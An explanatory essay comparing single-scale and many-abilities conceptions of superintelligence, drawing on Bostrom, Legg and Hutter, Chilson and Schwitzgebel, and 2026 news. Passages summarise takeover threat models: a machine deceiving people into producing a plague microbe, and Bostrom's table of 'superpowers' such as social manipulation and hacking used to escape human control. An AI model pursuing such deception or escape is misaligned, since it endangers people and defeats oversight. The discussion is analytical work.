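# How superintelligence is pictured: enlarged human intelligence or a broader kind of mind

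## What the two pictures are and the terms they use

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually an artificial one, that far exceeds human beings in cognitive ability. Philosophers, AI researchers and, more recently, legislators argue about what such a mind would do, whether people could control it and whether anyone should build it. These arguments depend on assumptions about what it would be good at, and two pictures are common. In the first, a superintelligence has much more of the ability that clever people have, so it reasons faster, proves more and plans further ahead. In the second, intelligence includes a wider set of abilities, such as dealing with people, reading their feelings and getting things done in messy real-world situations. A superintelligence might then have all of these abilities, lack some of them, or have a pattern of strengths that no human has.

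Suppose two AI systems can prove theorems that no mathematician can. When a customer writes "Fine, forget it", one system marks the complaint as resolved, while the other recognizes that the customer is furious. Only the second system fits the standard definitions of "superintelligence", but much of the writing that starts from those definitions goes on to describe something closer to the first.

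### From Good to Bostrom

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, this means the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best historian at history. The definition doesn't make clear whether diplomacy counts as an intellectual activity, but if it does, the machine also has to beat the best diplomat.

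Good's argument requires a machine to surpass people at only one of "all the intellectual activities", designing machines. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A machine that beat every engineer at designing machines but was hopeless at everything else would start the same process. The argument as he stated it has no step for money, staff or suppliers, though one might object that designing machines in practice takes all of these, and so some skill with people.

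Three decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made breadth an explicit part of the definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in "practically every field", including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". A mind that was brilliant at proving theorems but failed at conversation would therefore not qualify. He left open whether the mind is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. But he excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do some things that no individual can, but they aren't intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

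Bostrom kept to the broad reading. In his answer to a question the website Edge put to its contributors, *WHAT WILL CHANGE EVERYTHING?* (2009), he described intelligence as a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as "book-smarts". Later writers usually quote the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which counts a mind as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). This definition no longer names examples, and "virtually all" allows exceptions, as "practically every" did in 1998. The phrase "of interest" is new, and it doesn't specify whose interests count. Someone who cares about physics and military strategy will list different domains from someone who cares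 about nursing and teaching, though a list that left out dealing with other people altogether would be strange.

Bostrom's own 1998 paper is an example of the later narrowing. After naming wisdom and social skills, he bases his estimate of when machines might catch up largely on a count of the brain's operations. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 5 × 10^3 synapses each, signals cross each synapse about 10^2 times a second, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits. He puts the total at 10^17 operations a second. (Hans Moravec's estimate, scaled up from the retina, is 10^14.) Bostrom adds that hardware is only half of the problem, and he imagines machines learning as a child does, by interacting with adults. But the quantity he tracks is processing power, which doesn't measure wisdom in particular.

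The 2014 book also has a scenario in which a superintelligence sets out to destroy humanity with a plague. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) retells it: the machine designs a microbe, then co-opts or tricks people into getting the supplies and making it. Readers remember the machine as a microbiologist and strategist, but it also needs the social skill to deceive people, or the plan would not get past the design. Readers who picture only a scientist are assuming that skill without noticing.

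The word recently gained an official meaning in the United States that has little to do with the senses discussed here. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), published by Fox Business, reports that federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. The order's preamble mentions achievements across science, medicine and nearly every other domain, which sounds a little like Bostrom, but its definition does not. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, unless later presidential action or an act of Congress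 changes that (the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new definition). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* cover any machine-based system that can, for objectives that people define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films would seem to qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the term is likely to be confused with the scientists' sense. In what follows, "superintelligence" always has the scientists' sense, in Bostrom's 2014 wording, and anything that merely falls under the federal term is called an AI system.

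### Three questions inside one word

Part of the confusion comes from the word "intelligence." People who use it are often answering three questions at once, and someone who has settled one can easily assume the other two are settled too.

On the single-scale view, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model, every mind has a place, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have offered a formula that gives any agent a single number. On the many-abilities view, intelligence is a set of different abilities, and there is no one correct way to combine them into a rank. Someone who counts many abilities as part of intelligence can hold either view. Bostrom includes social skill and wisdom, yet in passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from his 2014 book, he describes a machine climbing from far below the human baseline to rough parity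 with it, then to parity with all of humanity combined, then well beyond. The psychologist Howard Gardner also includes a wide range of abilities, but he thinks humans are equipped for a number of more specific operations, with no all-purpose mechanism behind them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that picking out objects in a cluttered scene, grasping with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues all require intelligence. IQ test puzzles don't measure grasping at all. Even when discussing only humans, two people who hold the many-abilities view can disagree about which abilities count, without disagreeing about ranking or about machines. For example, one might include a surgeon's manual skill and the other might leave it out.

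In 1998, Bostrom considered simulating a brain neuron by neuron as one route to artificial intelligence. Such a simulation, sped up a thousandfold, would out-think any person but keep a human pattern of talents and blind spots. Machines could also reach a high level in other ways, without that pattern. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building on the philosopher Susan Schneider, point out that a system might match a human overall while doing better at some tasks and worse at others, so long as the differences balance. So someone can believe that intelligence lies on a single scale and still expect the machines on it to be very unlike people.

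Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman capacity in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes includes surprising mistakes in a domain where the system otherwise excels. They also reject the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. They treat this as separate from the claim that humanlike patterns are probably a small part of what general intelligence could look like.

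The picture of an enlarged human intellect usually combines three ideas: intelligence is a single quantity, it is mostly reasoning, and the mind that has it is much like ours. The claims in the broader picture are less closely linked. Some of its supporters mainly want to count social and emotional ability as part of intelligence, while others mainly expect a strange pattern of abilities. Evidence for either claim does little to support the other, because a machine with superb emotional judgement might have an entirely human pattern of abilities, and one with a bizarre pattern might have no social ability at all.

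### Cognitive profiles

One way to keep the three questions apart is to look at a mind's cognitive profile, its strengths and weaknesses across different abilities, before trying to give it an overall score. Sotos draws profiles as radar diagrams with twenty spokes, one for each domain. The further out a system's line crosses a spoke, the better the system performs in that domain. A grey circle represents a human. In his made-up example, the superintelligence lies outside the circle on all but three spokes, while a savant system lies outside it on only two. Sotos counts both a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold as savants, though they differ greatly in complexity. He also draws a person who works with savant software, whose line never falls inside the human circle and extends beyond it where the software is strong.

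The human outline is a circle only because each spoke measures performance relative to people, which makes everything else look uneven. If the spokes measured performance relative to dolphins instead, and included echolocation, the human outline would be uneven.

The diagram also tempts the eye to compare areas, which is a mistake. With twenty evenly spaced spokes and scores r₁ to r₂₀, the area inside an outline with straight edges is

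½ sin 18° × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r₂₀r₁),

so it depends on which domains happen to sit next to each other. Give a person a score of 1 everywhere, and the sum in the brackets is 20. Give a savant 5 on two spokes and 0.5 on the other eighteen. If its two strong domains are neighbours, the sum is 34.25 and the savant looks bigger than the person. Move one other domain in between them and the sum falls to 14, so the savant now looks smaller, though nobody has changed a single score. The choice of domains matters in the same way. Split mathematics into ten spokes and leave "getting on with people" as one, and a theorem prover will seem to be good at nearly everything.

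One comparison, dominance, holds however the domains are ordered or weighted. One system dominates another if its outline lies outside the other's on every spoke, which means it is better at everything on the chart. Sotos's superintelligence does not dominate a human being, because there are three domains where it doesn't come out ahead. It still meets the 2014 definition, because the word "virtually" allows exceptions. But a person who cared only about those three domains would have no reason to call it superior, and the definition doesn't specify which domains they are. They could be minor skills such as juggling or important ones such as judgement.

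### The general factor and orthogonality

The general factor, or g, is a large part of why some people believe in a single scale of intelligence. When many people take a range of mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and g is the statistical factor that summarises this pattern. Because g describes how members of a population differ from one another, it does not by itself show that one mechanism produces all the scores, or that the same scores would correlate in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests. They think this plainly does not establish human-level general intelligence, since the tests at best track wider ability only in humans.

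The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goals one has, so a brilliant mind could devote itself to something pointless or cruel without making any error of reasoning. Philosophers dispute whether that still holds for a mind with the "general wisdom" of Bostrom's 1998 definition, if wisdom includes judging which goals are worth having.

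## Superintelligence as more of a single quantity

In his lectures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky often draws a horizontal line with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. This is roughly how people picture intelligence in everyday life, and he thinks it is parochial. For talking about AI, he prefers a second line, described in *My Childhood Role Model*. The mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, and a superintelligence would be somewhere on the unmarked stretch to the right.

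People deal socially only with other people, so they see a short stretch of the line and take it for the whole. *Plenty of room above us*, a similar essay, argues that the human level is not a natural plateau, because neurons fire slowly and a skull has to fit through a primate's birth canal, while computers have neither limit. This is a good argument against treating the cleverest person as a ceiling, but it leaves open what minds further along the line would be good at. Einstein marks the top of the human range because of his physics. If the drawing had a great diplomat or nurse in his place, it would show a different quantity, and it isn't obvious that the village idiot would come last on it.

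### From a ladder to a curve

In 2014, Bostrom applied this picture to change over time, describing a machine that first matches one person, then all of humanity combined. In the passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he places the AI systems of the time far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He was probably right, since a system that is worse than people at nearly everything will score lower however its scores are combined. But as a machine gets closer to people overall, reasonable metrics can give more varied results, so they are least likely to give the same answer about when it matches them.

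Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also need a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that an exponential curve might plot intelligence against time, but intelligence can't be what grows exponentially unless minds have a linear order.

Saying that intelligence is doubling requires a unit of measurement, like those for length or money, as well as an order. Suppose a machine scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years, which looks explosive. Replacing each score with its logarithm to base 2 gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress, even though the years stay in the same order. A forecaster can avoid this problem by plotting something that already has a unit, such as the hours a machine takes to design its successor. But that curve shows only design speed, and the forecaster needs a further argument to draw conclusions about diplomacy or medicine.

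### Three ways to have more

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that split into parts. Its owners can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice. *Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, says it thinks at least as fast as a typical person but is "qualitatively much more intelligent".

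Speed is easy to express as a single number. A machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person gets through a year of thought in just under nine hours. A person's ten-second pause before answering lasts nearly three hours for the machine, so experiments and other people would constantly hold it up. Speeding up a mind would also leave its blind spots in place. A tactless person thinking 1,000 times as fast would still be tactless, though they would have more time to consider what to say.

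One can count the members of a collective, but doubling their number rarely doubles what the group achieves. Bostrom's 2014 book allows a group to count as a superintelligence, which his 1998 paper did not, but only if its overall performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. No present-day company or scientific community meets that standard.

Quality is closest to what Yudkowsky's line is meant to show, and it's the only one of the three without a unit. A million very fast mice presumably still couldn't prove a theorem. This makes it plausible that mice and people differ in the quality of their intelligence, but it doesn't show how big the difference is or whether the next step up from people would be of the same kind.

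### Six superpowers

Bostrom's chapter on what a superintelligence could do describes something broader than the enormous calculator critics sometimes portray. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, he allows that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and he names six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to a machine trying to take control of the world.

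| Superpower | What the machine would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, getting support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
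| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over |

Bostrom includes social manipulation on his list, but he counts social skill only as a means. Every use in that row is something the machine does to people to get something else. The list leaves out comforting someone, keeping a friend and noticing that a colleague would rather be left alone, which take much of the same understanding. These omissions are reasonable in a list about seizing control, where only the uses matter, but they make it a poor inventory of what a broad mind would contain.

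The summary also mentions that an AI with strong research skills might build its own social skills. If that works, an uneven profile at the start hardly matters, because the AI can use one ability to gain the others. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a reader pointed out that a machine with superhuman powers of manipulation could also get human AI researchers to help it. This is the best reason to treat a many-sided mind as if it had one quantity, but it depends on how easily one ability can be used to gain another. A machine might write an excellent learning algorithm and still need data from years of dealings with people to train it.

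### Legg and Hutter's formula

None of this defines the quantity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do. They went through definitions by psychologists and drew out what these had in common: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent. Formally it's a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
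- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The goal is implicit in the environment. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" wins half the time.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V is between 0 and 1.
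- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine". A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ adds up the results over every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many.

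Equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total, so some environments have to count for more. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an IQ test would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

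To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A gets rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 in them, and Agent B gets 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8.

A: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525

B: 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5

A is more intelligent than B by this measure, though B does four times as well in two of the three environments. A's lead comes entirely from the simplest environment, and other weights would reverse the ranking.

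A single number can reflect a broad conception of intelligence. On Legg and Hutter's measure, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very low total because it would collect a very high reward at chess but little elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would have a higher total. Their scale also isn't limited to humanlike minds. They decline to list the capacities that make up intelligence because it might result from capacities that humans don't have.

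Still, the measure mostly rewards breadth across simple environments. Chess already has a small weight, because describing it takes a fair number of bits. Describing a hospital ward would take vastly more. If the shortest description ran to a million bits, the ward's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and handling it perfectly would add nothing noticeable to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter expect a very high scorer to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Hospital wards may be among those complex ones, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee it.

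### What the score depends on

No program can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of these may run forever, with no general method for telling which. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore use an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they concede that building a practical test isn't straightforward. Legg and Hutter reasonably reply that mathematicians have a good definition of randomness even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

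The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and so each weight by at most a fixed factor. Legg and Hutter admitted that the switch could still change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple.

Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how bad it could get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity, updates on what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected reward. (No computer could run it exactly.)

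Suppose that AIXI's first action is "left", and that in some environment going left brings the lowest possible reward for ever, while any other first action brings the highest. If the reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

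Experience corrects a bad starting point when the task is to predict a sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a change of machine then adds only a limited number of errors. An agent that acts has no such guarantee. In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary rule will bring zero reward for ever. It therefore follows the rule as long as the rewards are tolerable, and never finds out that its belief was false.

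Leike and Hutter call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. They report that one attempt to define one, by looking for a stable average over all machines, failed because no such average exists. Another idea is to require that programs can be translated to and from a standard machine with little overhead, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

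Dominance doesn't provide a single scale either, at least over all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, one can build an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's at the point where they first differ, or one that does the reverse, so neither agent does better everywhere. People don't face all computable environments, and one system might well dominate another on a list of tasks they care about. The results don't rule this out, but they undermine the hope that mathematics would supply the weights without anyone having to choose them.

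*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses "intelligence realism" for the belief that intelligence is a single, universal capacity measurable in any system. The paper reads Legg and Hutter's weights as an expression of this belief, since adding up rewards from different environments assumes that success in one is comparable with success in another. Realists needn't claim that any two minds can be clearly ranked. According to the paper, realists can accept that different systems are best under different limits on time or memory.

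### Geniuses and multiples

Executives at AI companies usually compare superintelligence with people. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase vividly conveys how much such a system could get done, but taken on its own, it also implies much that nobody has argued for. Human geniuses tend to be curious and to want credit, and most can explain their work to colleagues. They also need sleep and spend years on a problem. The inhabitants of a country usually share laws and some loyalty. A program could solve everything a genius can without having any of these traits or working at anything like a human pace.

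On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports. He presumably just meant enormously smarter and more capable. It's not clear what the number would measure if he meant it literally. IQ scores have no true zero, so a score twice as high doesn't mean twice the intelligence. Legg–Hutter scores stay below 1, and Leike and Hutter mention a natural way of setting them that gives an agent acting at random a score of 1/2, so on that version no agent can score even twice as high as a random one.

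Wang's argument starts from a claim made the day before, when a mathematician at Anthropic said they had used the company's Claude model to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Common Dreams describes the claim as unverified. Outlook India says that the hypothesis remains unsolved, and reports a smaller result by an unreleased Claude model, which raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Wang treated the proof as a turning point. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports his view that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, and that many physicists would call the atomic bomb a "homework problem" beside it. According to Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Wang concludes that the remaining obstacles to models far surpassing people in every field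 are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence.

This is a very pure example of single-scale reasoning. Wang ranks tasks by how much intellect they demand, finds a machine near the top of the ranking and infers that it can do everything lower down. The inference often works for people, because someone who can do very hard mathematics can usually learn bookkeeping. Wang applies it to a machine too, though he departs from the human pattern on speed, expecting progress too fast for people to follow. But according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, he also speaks of an "alien mind that we don't understand". If the mind really is alien, its success at the hardest task is weak evidence that it can do the easier ones.

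Part of the disagreement here is about words, because the two sides could agree on everything a machine can do and still describe it differently. Someone who counts practical ability as intelligence would say that a machine without know-how lacks an important kind of intelligence, while Wang would say it is intelligent enough but lacks know-how.

### From "more intelligent" to "better at everything that matters"

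*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's book moves between three conceptions of intelligence, among them the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks and a measurable quantity along a single dimension. If "superintelligent" means better than people in virtually all domains, then a superintelligence is better in virtually all domains by definition, and nobody needs evidence for it. If it means having a great deal of some quantity, the same conclusion takes several premises:

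1. Minds as different as people and machines have more or less of one quantity. This needs evidence that their abilities rise and fall together, which factor analyses of AI scores can help to supply. It also needs a choice of weights, which evidence alone won't settle.
2. Machines can have far more of this quantity than any person. This needs evidence too, but the limits on skulls and neurons already make it plausible.
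3. The quantity is what brings success outside the tests that measure it, including success with people. This needs evidence, for example from studies of persuasion.
4. A mind with enough of it can quickly acquire whatever abilities it lacks. This needs evidence about how fast machines learn from the world, as well as about how well they reason.
5. Other people, slow experiments and shortages of money or materials won't hold it back much. This needs evidence field by field.
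6. The domains in which it excels include everything that matters. Measurements can show where a machine excels, but what matters is a value judgement.

The usual support for the third premise is human history. In his 2009 answer to the Edge question, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to its brains, which made complex social organisation and the accumulation of knowledge possible. The 2014 book similarly argues that slightly expanded mental faculties let people pass on culture better than other animals do, so much greater intelligence would bring extreme power. In the reading-group discussion, a participant asked why this should be attributed to general intelligence, when the improvement might have been specific to storing and communicating information. If so, the rise of humanity is evidence for the power of a particular, largely social ability, and a machine could have far more reasoning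 power than any person without having more of that ability.

The fourth premise is doubtful even for AIXI, the best reasoner in theory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better on Earth than AIXI would, because they start out knowing a lot about it. AIXI would outperform Google's self-driving system in environments unrelated to driving, but it would be unsafe to ride with while it learned to drive. AIXI might eventually become the better driver, but the argument from "more intelligent" to "better" needs an estimate of how long that would take and what would happen on the road in the meantime.

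## Intelligence as many abilities without one ranking

In his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*, the psychologist Howard Gardner divided human intelligence into seven kinds. Schools mostly test two of them, linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. The other five are musical intelligence, spatial intelligence, bodily intelligence, understanding other people, and understanding oneself. Gardner denied that they all depend on a single all-purpose mechanism. Separate mechanisms would explain why small children pick up a language without lessons while most adults struggle to reason about abstract propositions.

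Gardner wrote about people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel extend the case to animals and machines, and their argument doesn't require seven intelligences or any other specific number.

### No correct set of weights

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others.
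3. There is no correct way to sort goals and environments into types, or to decide how much each type should count.
4. So any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary.

The first premise is close to Legg and Hutter's own definition, so the two sides largely agree about what intelligence is. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists every type of task, gives each a weight, tests a system and combines the results, perhaps with a rule that severe incompetence at something important lowers the overall score. This method, Model X, gives the system an intelligence of 3.56, but some equally plausible Model Y, or nearly so, will give a very different figure. Leike and Hutter's results on reference machines are a mathematical example of the same problem.

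The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, though, because two plausible models may disagree about some pairs of minds and agree about others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

They also make a separate, empirical claim that when abilities correlate only weakly, combining them into one number loses a great deal of information. If all abilities rose and fell together, there would still be no correct weights, but nobody would need any, because every choice of weights would produce the same ranking.

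### Rankings that survive any weights

In the earlier example, agent A earned 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 in the three environments, and agent B earned 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. Legg and Hutter's weights, which halve with each extra bit, put A narrowly ahead because they give the first environment 4/7 of the total weight, or about 57%. A leads only if that share is more than 6/11, or about 55%. With equal weights, B wins by 0.667 to 0.433.

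A third agent, C, earns 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. It beats A by 0.05, 0.7 and 0.7, and B by 0.55, 0.1 and 0.1. All six differences are positive, so C dominates both and has the highest total under any weights.

The weights still determine how far ahead C is. C scores 1.06 times as much as A if only the first environment counts, and 4.5 times as much if only the other two count.

Bostrom's 2014 definition compares machines with people domain by domain instead of adding up their scores, so it is close to a claim of dominance and makes sense even if there is no single scale. It does allow exceptions. Suppose a machine scores 5 in nineteen domains and 0.5 in the twentieth, while a person scores 1 in each. A weighted average puts the person ahead only if the twentieth domain gets more than 8/9 of the weight, which hardly anyone would accept. However, averages mislead when the other abilities depend on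 the weak one. A machine that designs superb experiments but can't tell when its results are nonsense might be useless as a scientist.

Dominance also depends on the list of abilities. If we add a fourth environment in which C earns 0.1 and A earns 0.3, C no longer dominates A. Dividing an ability into finer ones can destroy dominance but never create it, so a claim of dominance gets harder to sustain as people distinguish more abilities.

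Without a single scale for intelligence, its growth can't be plotted as a single numerical curve. Suppose that four yearly versions of a system score 10, 20, 40 and 80 at mathematics, and 10, 11, 12 and 13 at negotiation. Each version scores higher than the one before at both, so everybody can agree that the system is improving. But a forecaster who counts only mathematics will report that intelligence doubles every year, while one who counts only negotiation will report that it rises slowly.

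Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* collects examples of people in the industry assuming such a scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", then extrapolated the trend. The grade levels are defensible as a loose claim of dominance, since a high schooler can do almost any schoolwork better than a preschooler. But extrapolating the trend requires knowing the distances between the grades as well as their order.

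### Savants and strangers

Susan Schneider's objection to the single scale concerns AI systems that come before superintelligence. In "The Global Brain Argument", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss at length, she uses "strict AGI" for artificial general intelligence that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chatbots already do some things far better than anyone can, so they would have to be "dumbed down" to meet that standard. They are also worse than ordinary adults at other things, and she calls them savant systems. Her examples include Llama 2, a model from 2023, so newer models may no longer have some of the weaknesses she had in mind.

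Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to come before superintelligence may be caught off guard. A savant system, with strengths already far beyond ours, could become a superintelligence by filling the gaps in its abilities one at a time, without ever resembling a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us. A strange intelligence need not be a lesser one. They distinguish outward familiarity, acting as people do, from inward familiarity, doing so by the same mechanisms. Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only outward familiarity. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, whose nervous systems evolved very differently. But even an octopus has to find food, get around and mate. AI systems share none of this with us, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be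 the strangest intelligence people have yet met.

They may overstate this. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes them seem familiar in a way no octopus does. But this outward familiarity is weak evidence about their mechanisms, and different mechanisms can fail in different places.

Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, and an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) that labelled the original correctly will get the new version badly wrong. Critics have concluded that the classifier never grasped the category. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People make mistakes too when they see optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general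 intelligence.

They conclude that a single absurd mistake or brilliant result is poor evidence of whether a system has broad ability.

### Realists, pluralists and a desert ant

Some pluralists go further and deny that different kinds of mind can be compared at all. Oldenburg and colleagues set out three claims on each side, which they treat as the ends of a continuum:

| | Intelligence realism | Intelligence pluralism |
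|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal computational process | Several processes with no common measure |
| How to study it | Science can discover the universal process | Researchers can understand each process only in its own setting |
| Comparing minds | Minds rank by how well they approximate the universal process | Comparisons across kinds of system are impossible or meaningless |

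The pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This method suits featureless ground but would work very poorly in a forest, where there are obstacles to avoid and landmarks to use. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a label human observers impose on what the ant does.

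The realists have the stronger argument in that last exchange. An ant that combines distances and directions into a bearing for home is doing a calculation that a hiker in fog might also do. But facing the same problem doesn't give us a single ranking of the two, because the ant's method may still work better in the desert and the hiker's usual method better in the forest.

Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a serious problem. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature succeed in its own surroundings, then every surviving species has it, including slime moulds, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, might then be more useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid most of this problem by giving up the complete ranking but keeping degrees of generality, so they can still say that a person achieves a wider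 range of goals than a chess program.

### Better gadgets or a faster Einstein

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years against treating intelligence as a quantity. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, includes Pinker's essay and his reply to Aaronson's objections. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would later. By this definition, whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether the team wants to win or lose, and it might also depend on whether the game follows professional or college rules. So he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects the future to bring "just better and better gadgets".

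Pinker is right that nobody can call a strategy intelligent without naming a goal. But one mind can serve many goals, so the variety of goals doesn't show that intelligence is made up of many gadgets. A good coach, for example, can learn both sets of rules and could work out how to lose on purpose.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times as fast as the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If brains compute, such a machine is possible in principle, and Aaronson thought almost anyone would call it superintelligent.

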